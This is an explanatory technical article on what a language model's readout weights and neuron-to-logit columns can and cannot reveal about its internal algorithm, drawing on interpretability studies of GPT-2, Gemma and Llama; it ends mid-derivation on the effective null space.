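# What a neural network's readout weights can and cannot show about its internal algorithm

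## Readout weights, upstream computation and kinds of evidence

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training. The people who train a network usually do not know how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working assumption that training produces weights that implement an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps.

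A network's last weights, called readout weights, are the easiest to interpret because each one connects an internal quantity to a named output, such as a word or a digit. They turn the network's final internal activations (the numbers it has computed for a given input) into one raw score, a logit, for each possible output. Everything before those activations is upstream computation. Researchers have often inferred the upstream computation from the readout weights, reasoning that if the weights look like the last step of a known procedure, the network presumably runs that procedure. Whether this inference holds depends on what the readout weights are and on what else the researcher has examined.

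### One input through a small transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and a very small transformer has all the parts that matter here. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For the input "50 80 =", the right output is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

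The network first looks up each of the three symbols in its embedding matrix, $W_E$, to get a vector of 128 numbers, then adds a second learned vector that marks the symbol's position. This sum begins a running total at each position, and every later part of the network adds its output to that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which does no processing itself.

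Attention comes next and is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of the four attention heads assigns a weight to every position visible from "=", uses those weights to mix what the positions hold, and adds the result to the stream at "=". Without this step, the vector at "=" would contain no information about 50 or 80.

The stream then feeds a layer of 512 neurons, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream. Its activation is that sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector of 128 numbers, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream.

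Finally the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at "=" into 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit for answer $c$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

Large language models repeat the attention and MLP steps dozens of times and choose among tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also have a step that the small network lacks, the final normalisation, which rescales the stream just before $W_U$. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied, this step divides the final vector $z$ by its root-mean-square size,

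$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the vector's length, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, the same contribution from one component moves the logits less when the rest of the stream is large.

### The two readout matrices

In the small network, $W_U$ has 113 rows and 128 columns. Each row corresponds to one possible answer, and the logit for that answer is the dot product of the row and the final vector. Each column corresponds to one coordinate of the residual stream. The columns are less interpretable because the individual coordinates are an accident of training. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a network with identical behaviour.

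Neurons do not have this problem, because the cut-off at zero applies to each of them separately. It is therefore useful to skip the stream and connect neurons to logits in one step. If $W_{out}$ is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, the neuron-to-logit map is

$$W_L = W_U W_{out}$$

with 113 rows and 512 columns. A row lists how strongly each neuron pushes one answer up or down. A column lists what one neuron adds to every logit per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron's column has 0.5 in the row for 17 and −0.2 in the row for 40. An activation of 3 then adds 1.5 to the logit for 17 and takes 0.6 from the logit for 40. Rotating the stream does not affect any of this: if $R$ is the rotation, $W_U$ becomes $W_U R^T$, $W_{out}$ becomes $R W_{out}$, and the two rotations cancel in the product. (Many papers write vectors as rows instead of columns, which swaps the roles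 of rows and columns in both matrices.)

$W_L$ does not account for the whole output. Writing $x$ for the stream just before the MLP and $m$ for the 512 activations, and leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{logits} = W_U x + W_L m.$$

Nanda and colleagues drop the first term because the path around the MLP contributes little in their trained networks. That is an empirical fact about those networks, and $W_L$ cannot show it. So even the claim that $W_L$ carries nearly all of the output depends on evidence from outside the matrix.

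### Function and algorithm

The function a network computes pairs each input with an output, and the algorithm is the sequence of internal steps that produces this pairing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it to Marr and Poggio's 1979 work in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

Two people can add 47 and 38 by different methods. One adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1. The other adds 40 to 47 and takes away 2. Both get 85, and they would agree on every other sum too, so comparing their answers could never show that their methods differ. Looking at their intermediate steps would show it, because the second person reaches 87 along the way and the first never does. Interfering with a step would also show it. If someone made the first person forget the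 carry, the answer would drop to 75, but the second person's answer would stay the same because that method doesn't use a carry here.

Sharkey and colleagues use the small addition network to make the same point about machines. A person might do the sum with carries, but the network, a transformer, learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

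### Four bodies of evidence

Someone who wants to recover a network's algorithm can work from the readout weights alone, from those weights plus recorded activations, from all the network's weights, or from interventions on the running network.

An analysis of the readout weights alone uses $W_U$, the neurons' output vectors and the product of the two, $W_L$, without running any inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the standard method for language models, which is to multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest and lowest values. These are the tokens the neuron most strongly promotes and suppresses. The method is appealing because the weights are the same for every input. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) objects to methods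 that run the model because an explanation built from particular inputs may fail on others. However, Avrahamy and colleagues also ran text through the models and removed parts of the neurons' weight vectors to check that their descriptions matched what the neurons do.

Recorded activations add evidence about the network's internal state on particular inputs. Two popular techniques rely on them, although people often describe both as ways of reading weights. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network had stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies $W_U$ to the output of a single component, such as one attention head, to estimate its contribution to a logit; *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens. Both techniques apply the readout weights to a vector that exists only once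 the network has run on an input, so a different prompt gives a different vector and possibly a different result.

Joshi and colleagues group the logit lens with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. They say these methods show that information can be recovered from a layer, but not that the layer computes it or that later layers use it.

A network's full set of weights includes the embedding, the attention matrices and the neurons' input weights as well as the readout. The 2026 paper *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no way to run them, and compares the task to reading a program. A person can read the weights of simple enough networks. For example, a transformer with no attention or MLP layers reduces to the product $W_U W_E$, and Elhage and colleagues show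 that such a network can at best approximate how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Interventions change something inside the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to some other fixed value, and measures how the output changes. McGrath and colleagues used values recorded on 15 other prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network had on a different input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give an example that needs three runs:

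1. The model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The model completes a matching sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome".
3. The researcher repeats the Colosseum run with one stored vector from the Eiffel Tower run in place of the original.

Patching the vector at the word "Tower" in layer 20 changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens, applied to the same vector, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary.

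Ranking interventions above a complete set of weights is slightly odd, because anyone who has all the weights can calculate every activation and the result of every intervention. McGrath and colleagues note that this makes neural networks unusual objects of causal study, since the researcher knows the whole causal model, down to each parameter, and lacks only the meaning of the parameters. The full weights determine the answers that interventions provide, but nobody can find those answers just by looking at the weights. The readout weights alone are less informative, because they leave out most of the network and the missing part cannot be calculated from them.

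### Direct, indirect and total effect

The phrase "this neuron affects the output" is ambiguous, because a neuron can affect the output directly or through later components. Causal inference has a standard way to separate these effects, using a graph with three nodes. A is the component of interest, M is all the components after it, and Y is a logit. Arrows run from A to Y, from A to M, and from M to Y. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains this structure with a medical example. A drug acts on a disease, but it also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease.

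The definitions follow from what one holds fixed when A changes.

- The total effect is the change in Y when A changes and M is free to respond.
- The direct effect is the change in Y when A changes and M stays at its original value.
- The indirect effect is the change in Y when A stays at its original value and M takes the value it would have had if A had changed.

If $Y = 2A + M$ and $M = 3A$, changing A from 1 to 0 has a direct effect of −2 on Y and an indirect effect of −3 through M, for a total of −5. If instead $M = -2A$, the direct effect is still −2, but the indirect effect is +2, so the total is zero. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total in these examples because the equations are linear. This isn't guaranteed in a real network, though Vig and colleagues were surprised to find it approximately true in the language models they tested for gender bias.

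In that study, the change is to the prompt, and the neurons or attention heads serve as M. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the word. The part of the effect that passes through a particular neuron is measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

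Ablation, when the later layers are free to respond, measures a total effect. Direct logit attribution measures a direct one, and McGrath and colleagues show why. The final vector is a sum of component outputs $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, so with the normalisation's scale $\sigma$ held at its original value and its gains written as a diagonal matrix $G$,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, W_U G \sum_j h_j.$$

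Setting $h_i$ to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logits by $W_U G h_i / \sigma$, which is exactly the component's direct logit attribution with the normalisation included. No experiment is needed to find this change, because the last step is linear and its weights are known. Joshi and colleagues' warning that observation does not justify causal claims therefore applies fully to the indirect effect but hardly at all to the direct one.

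Even this calculation requires more than the readout weights. A neuron's contribution $h_i$ is its activation times its output vector, and only the output vector is among the weights. In a network without a final normalisation, such as the small one above, $W_L$ therefore gives each neuron's direct effect per unit of activation. In a network with one, the product must include the gains, as $W_U G W_{out}$, and one must still divide by $\sigma$, which changes from input to input. Neither product contains the activations, the inputs that cause them, or the steps by which earlier layers compute them.

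## What the readout says about a single neuron: its direct effect on the output

A neuron's column in the neuron-to-logit map gives the change in each logit, along the direct path, when the neuron's activation rises by one. Researchers usually want to draw a looser conclusion from the column, such as "this neuron promotes words about food". That conclusion needs more care, because a token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, and because some neurons have negative activations, which reverse the direction of the effect.

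### One column, step by step

Write $w_j$ for the output vector of neuron $j$ and $z$ for the final vector in the residual stream, so that the logits are $\ell = W_U G z / \sigma$, with $G$ and $\sigma$ as before. Raising the neuron's activation by $\delta$ adds $\delta w_j$ to $z$. If every later component and $\sigma$ stay as they were, the logits change by

$$\Delta \ell = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\, k_j, \qquad k_j = W_U G w_j.$$

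The vector $k_j$ is the neuron's column of $W_L$ with the gains included. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of its input's coordinates from each coordinate, but this step is linear, so one can build it into the weights beforehand.

In a real network $\sigma$ does not quite stay as it was, since adding $w_j$ changes the length of $z$. Differentiating with $\sigma$ free to respond gives

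$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_j} = \frac{k_j}{\sigma} - \frac{z \cdot w_j}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\,\ell,$$

where $m_j$ is the activation. The extra term shrinks or stretches all the logits by the same proportion. It can make the network more or less confident, but it cannot change which output ranks above which. A few neurons, called entropy neurons, act mainly through this term. For the rest of this section $\sigma$ is fixed.

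Take a network with three possible outputs, red, green and blue (in that order), and two neurons:

$$W_L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose everything else in the network contributes nothing, so each output starts with a probability of one third. Let the first neuron have an activation of 2 and let $\sigma$ be 2. The neuron adds $\tfrac{2}{2}(3, 1, -1) = (3, 1, -1)$ to the logits, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If $\sigma$ is 4 instead, the same activation adds only $(1.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The outputs rank in the same order in both cases, but the size of the effect depends on $\sigma$, which is not in the matrix.

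### Only differences within a column count

The second neuron has the larger entries for green and blue, but it doesn't change the probabilities. With an activation of 2 it adds 2 to each logit, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities at one third. Someone who used the scores to list the outputs this neuron promotes would wrongly include all three, because all three scores are positive.

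The first neuron has a milder version of the same problem. Its entry for green is positive, but green's probability fell from 33.3% to 11.7%, because red gained more. What the column does fix is the odds between any two outputs:

$$\Delta \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\,(k_a - k_b).$$

For red against green this is $\tfrac{2}{2}(3 - 1) = 2$, and indeed $\log(0.867/0.117)$ is 2.

The usual remedy is to centre each column by subtracting its mean. The two columns above become $(2, 0, -2)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, which shows that the second neuron has no direct effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) does this once for the whole network by centring the unembedding matrix $W_U$ so that its rows average to zero, which also centres every column of $W_L$.

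Even a centred entry does not settle whether an output becomes more or less likely. Green's centred entry is zero, and its probability still fell. The exact rule is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial m_j} = \frac{p_c}{\sigma}\Big(k_c - \sum_i p_i k_i\Big),$$

so an output gains only if its entry exceeds the average of the column weighted by the current probabilities. At the start, with equal probabilities, that average was 1 and green stood exactly level with it. As red took over, the average rose towards 3 and green fell behind. These probabilities depend on the input, so nobody can compute the right baseline from the weights. The plain mean is a sensible stand-in, and it is what remains when one treats all outputs alike.

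Centring never changes the order of entries within a column, so a neuron's top 30 tokens are the same with or without it. But it does change which entries count as positive, and therefore how many outputs the neuron is said to promote or suppress.

### The sign of the activation

In the small addition network of the previous section, a neuron's activation is never below zero, so the neuron always pushes up the outputs at the top of its column. Most language models use other activation functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the neuron's weighted input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. For moderately negative inputs, the result is slightly negative, down to about −0.17. If the first neuron in the example had an activation of −2, it would add $(-3, -1, 1)$ to the logits, and blue, the output at the bottom of its column, would have a probability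 of 86.7%.

With a floor of −0.17 this might seem negligible, but Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to some of GPT-2's layers. Newer models have no floor at all. In the Llama and Gemma families each neuron has two input vectors, a gate $g$ and a second vector $u$, and its activation is

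$$m = f(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is what the neuron reads from the stream. The first factor is mostly positive and decides whether the neuron fires. The second can be any number, and usually decides the sign.

Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it that has two separate functions because its activation can be positive or negative. On computer code and technical text about plus and minus signs, its activation is positive, up to about 2.8, and it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" along with dashes and closing brackets. On a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.5, and it promotes words from the other end of its column, such as "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" in several languages, and "wait" and "waiting". The negative activation is larger in magnitude, so someone who read only the top of the column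 would miss the neuron's stronger effect. In a model of this type, a neuron may promote the words at either end of its column, and the activation is needed to tell which end applies.

### From columns to words

The idea that neurons promote recognisable groups of words comes mainly from 2022 work by Geva and colleagues. They write a neuron's effect on a token as a static score multiplied by a dynamic coefficient. The coefficient is the neuron's activation. The score is the token's entry in the neuron's column, which is the same for every input, so it seems possible to catalogue.

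To test whether people could make sense of the catalogue, they took ten random neurons from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and listed the 30 tokens with the highest static scores for each neuron. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns covering at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top of its list. In the Wikipedia model, the students could assign 55.1% of the listed tokens to some pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%.

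So the lists are clearly not noise, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern the students could see. Geva and colleagues think the true share that fits a pattern is higher, because the students saw rare words and word fragments without context. When they repeated the exercise on the summed output of whole layers, only 11.8% of GPT-2's tokens and 19.7% of the Wikipedia model's belonged to a pattern, excluding patterns made of punctuation and very common words. This is a good argument for looking at neurons one by one.

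A coherent list of top tokens does not show that those tokens become more likely when the neuron fires. An experiment on toxic language by Geva and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They picked by hand ten neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at 3 while a 24-layer GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to draw out abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. All ten neurons were in the later half of the model, and the layers above them were free to respond, so the experiment measured a total effect. That effect agrees with the direct effect in the columns, at least for these neurons, which were selected because their columns were so clear.

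The word "promoting" in their paper's title expresses a stronger claim, that layers build a prediction by raising the score of the eventual top token and only rarely by lowering the scores of its rivals. As evidence, they recorded the scores that the ten most influential neurons in a layer gave to particular tokens. In GPT-2, when a token rose to first place and stayed there, those neurons gave it a mean score of 1.3 and a highest score of 8.5. When a token lost first place, the mean was 0.1, and the lowest score (−3.6) was about as far from zero as the highest (4.0). Tokens apparently lost first place because other tokens' scores rose above theirs.

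These are raw scores without centring. The rule that a positive score raises a token's probability wrongly treats the softmax denominator as constant, as the example with green showed. The contrast between rising and falling tokens is safer than the individual signs, because a shift common to all tokens would affect both groups equally. Even so, the last few layers did not follow the pattern, and influential neurons there gave the leading token strongly negative scores.

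### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues explain part of that exception by sorting neurons according to the shape of their columns. They use two statistics besides the variance. If $X$ is an entry drawn at random from a column with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{s}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

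Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie far from all the others, and skew shows on which side they lie. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero, though some papers skip this step. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a column that is 1 for ten tokens and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of about 95 and a skew of about 10. If the 1s are changed to −1s, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes about −10. A column that is 1 for half of the tokens and −1 for the other half has zero skew, a kurtosis of −2 and a variance about a hundred times that of the first column.

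These are idealised versions of the three classes that they found in GPT-2 medium:

- A prediction neuron raises a small set of tokens and leaves the rest nearly alone. One of them raises the whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A partition neuron moves most of the vocabulary, for example by raising every token that begins with a space and lowering every token that does not.

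Gurnee and colleagues first used 100 million tokens of text to find neurons that fire on the same inputs in five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. Only about 1.2% of the neurons did so, and almost all of those in the later layers belong to one of the three classes. The statistics can be computed without text, so the researchers could compute them for every neuron. Prediction neurons become common after about the halfway point, and in the last layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, and similar in five models from another family, Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late layers both promote and suppress, which amends the earlier conclusion.

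Most of this describes weights. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), adds interventions. It reports that setting the output of these shared neurons to zero changes the model's predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons changes them very little. The change is measured as the overall distance between the old and new probabilities, which establishes that the neurons matter but cannot show that the words that lost probability were the ones at the top of the columns. The effect was especially large for shared neurons in early layers, which have most of the network between them and the output.

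Gurnee and colleagues ran the suppression neurons on text and found that those that lower the probability of years fire far more often when the next token is a year. They guess that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they temper the prediction neurons, so that many imprecise contributions combine into a better-calibrated prediction. The column correctly shows that each neuron lowers the probability of years, but a reader could wrongly infer from it that the neuron fires mostly where no year belongs.

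### Splitting a column into several

Most neurons have far messier columns than these, which mix several unrelated groups of words. In April 2026 Avrahamy and colleagues published ROTATE, a method for separating such mixtures without running the model. It uses high kurtosis as a sign that a direction stands for one concept. To support this, they examined neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They also tracked kurtosis in a newer OLMo model during training. It started near zero and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the network learns.

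ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ whose scores over the vocabulary have a higher kurtosis. It obtains $v$ by reflecting $w$ in a mirror whose orientation it learns, and it minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w),$$

where $\text{Kurt}(v)$ is the kurtosis of $v$'s scores. The first term rewards a sharp vocabulary profile, the second penalises straying from the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Left to repeat this, the procedure would keep finding the same direction, so after each round it hides the tokens with the most extreme scores. Fifty rounds give fifty directions, called vocabulary channels, which together reconstruct nearly all of $w$. Four runs from different random starts found much the same set.

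The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the faithfulness test, a language model used a channel's description to write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. The channel passed if the first set produced significantly higher activations. In the completeness test, a language model was given a text that had activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five. The comparison method used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

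| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: best autoencoder | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: best autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

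Chance for completeness is 0.20. These are good results for a method that finds its directions from weights alone, though the channel descriptions also drew on texts that activate the neuron. But every number in the table comes from the neurons' gate vectors, which belong to the input side, so the results aren't about readout weights. A simpler alternative to ROTATE, also tested on gate vectors, is to list the top tokens, hide them and repeat. It had a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%, both worse than chance. This is evidence against using plain token lists to work out what makes a neuron fire, but it doesn't show how well the lists describe what a neuron promotes.

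For output vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues used a different test. They inserted the vector in place of a word at the bottom of the model, in a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat whatever it is given. They then read the vector's content from the words the model produced. Removing one channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's own words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. So the channels of one neuron are largely separable, and the model can decode them. But a vector inserted at the bottom passes through every layer, whereas a neuron in layer 18 adds its vector to a stream in which an answer is already partly formed. The test therefore does not measure how the neuron affects the next word when it fires in ordinary text.

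All of a neuron's output channels also act at once when it fires, and a token's logit changes by their sum, so a list of channels should not be treated as a list of direct effects. If one channel raises the logit of "ride" by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.8, the neuron's direct effect on "ride" is zero, even though both channels may be real structure in the weights. The original column still gives the exact direct effect, even if it looks untidy. ROTATE is more useful for explaining why a column looks the way it does.

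### A case where the column and the intervention agree

A study of how GPT-2 small predicts years allows a direct comparison between readings of columns and an intervention. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that began in 1732 and ended in "the year 17", and looked at which two digits it predicted next. A sensible answer here is greater than 32. On average, the model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. Much of the computation happens in the MLPs of the last four of its twelve layers.

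Hanna and colleagues identified the neurons in the second-to-last of these layers that mattered most to the task. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and then by the neuron's activation for each start year. This gives a grid for each neuron, showing how much it directly raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer for each start year. They call this the logit lens, though it is a case of direct logit attribution.

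They worried that the method ignores the final normalisation, so they repeated the measurement with path patching, which replaces a component's contribution along one chosen route and leaves all other routes alone. They patched the direct route from the neuron to the logits, taking the replacement from the same sentence with 01 as the start year. The new grids showed essentially the same patterns as the original ones and differed only in magnitude. The same was true when they added up the ten most important neurons, or patched those ten as a group.

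The algebra explains most of this agreement. For a start year $y$, the two methods compute approximately

$$m_j(y)\,W_U w_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m_j(y) - m_j(01)}{\sigma}\,W_U G w_j.$$

Apart from the gains, both are multiples of the same column. Dividing by $\sigma$ accounts for a difference in magnitude, and $\sigma$ probably varied little between sentences because they all follow one template. Subtracting the activation for 01 could have changed how the pattern varies between start years, and unusual gains could have changed the pattern across answers, but neither did so noticeably. Path patching was the right comparison because it blocks the response of later layers, as the definition of a direct effect requires.

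Most of this layer's effect on the output is direct. Patching its direct route to the output lowered the model's performance by 56%, while patching its routes through the last layer lowered it by 16%. For the layer two places earlier, the figures were 14% and 39%, so even a correct reading of its direct effects would miss most of what it contributes.

### When the neuron fires, and why

Hanna and colleagues point out that none of the important neurons could compute "greater than" on its own. A neuron's activation scales its column without changing the column's shape, but the correct output has a different shape for each start year. For example, valid endings begin at 33 for 1732 and at 81 for 1780. The comparison therefore has to come from which neurons fire for which start years. One important neuron always favours later years. Another contributes nothing for start years between about 10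 and 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. Ten neurons added together give a rough version of the comparison, and 100 or 200 out of 3,072 give a much sharper one. All 3,072 columns together show what each neuron can add to the output, but without the activations they don't show which neurons contribute to the answer for 1732.

A neuron's direct effect on the output also depends on its activation, which for a simple neuron is $m_j = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$, where $w_{\text{in}}$ is the vector of its input weights and $x$ is its input. The neuron's readout column contains neither $w_{\text{in}}$ nor $x$, so two neurons with identical columns could fire on entirely different texts.

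*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the inputs that activate a feature, a direction inside the model, can differ from the outputs it promotes. The paper's opening example is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes words about war. Both descriptions are correct, but either alone would mislead. Together they suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

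To see how common this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of producing a description:

- from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which was the standard practice;
- from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores after multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which is a reading of the column;
- from the tokens whose logits change most when one forces the feature to a high value and lets the model run.

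Two tests evaluate each description. The input test checks whether sentences written to fit the description activate the feature more than neutral sentences do. In the output test, the model writes three sets of text, one with this feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and a language model has to pick the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

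Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and both kinds of output-based description did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time and those from column readings 71%. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions from column readings passed the output test 57% of the time and those from activating texts 49%. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the column reading correlational and the forced activation causal. That is fair for the total effect, which the forced activation measures, but the direct effect needs no such test. The two methods often gave similar descriptions.

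A pass rate of 71% on the input test is high for a method that uses no inputs. Evidently, many neurons and features are activated by inputs that resemble what they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this to activate "dead" features, ones for which nobody had found an activating text. With prompts built from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, they succeeded for 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. A neuron's column can therefore provide a reasonable first guess about what activates it, which then needs to be checked by running the model.

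The guess fails often enough that it needs to be checked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of 100 autoencoder features from Gemma-2 whose descriptions had passed both tests, and compared the descriptions from activating texts with those from the unembedding matrix. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as with a feature that responds to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% showed no clear relation. Real neurons may match less often, because autoencoder features are meant to be cleaner than neurons and the sample left out features that were hard to describe.

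The texts that activate a neuron show when it fires, but not why. In the GPT-2 study, the important neurons respond to the start year because a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to its last two digits and copy that information to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues found those heads by patching the paths into the MLPs. The neurons' columns would look the same if the year had arrived there another way.

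## Directions the readout ignores, and neurons that use them

In several language models, a last-layer neuron can affect the output through the final normalisation even if every entry in its column of the neuron-to-logit map is close to zero after centring. It can do this even though no later layer can use what it adds to the residual stream.

### The effective null space

The null space of $W_U$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $W_U v = 0$. Adding such a vector to the input of $W_U$ leaves every logit unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, $W_U$ has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, so a vector in its null space would have to be exactly perpendicular to all 50,257 rows. That rarely happens by chance, but a vector can be nearly perpendicular to all of them. Singular value decomposition finds such vectors by writing the matrix as

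$$W_U = U \Sigma V^T.$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and $\Sigma$ holds one singular value $s_i$ for each. A step of length 1 along $v_i$ changes the logits by a vector of length $s_i$. The $k$ directions with the smallest singular values span the effective null space.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, multiplied the normalisation's gains into GPT-2 Small's $W_U$ and found that the resulting matrix's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. They took the last 12 directions as the effective null space. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement, and Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, counted 40 such directions in the same model.

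The model leaves a dozen directions almost unused, which is odd because it has only 768 for 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so encourages a network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout. The version trained with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest.

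### Why the neuron can still matter

The conclusion that such a neuron does nothing rests on two premises:

1. The neuron's output vector lies almost entirely in the effective null space of $W_U$.
2. A change within that space cannot change the output.

Anyone can check the first premise from the weights. The second holds for the small addition network, which applies $W_U$ directly to the stream, but not for a network with a final normalisation, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, including the part that $W_U$ maps to zero.

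Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ with $W_U G n = 0$, and $n$ is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, $z$. If $\ell$ stands for the logits without the neuron, the new logits are

$$\frac{W_U G (z + n)}{\sigma(z+n)} = \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert n \rVert^2 / \lVert z \rVert^2}}.$$

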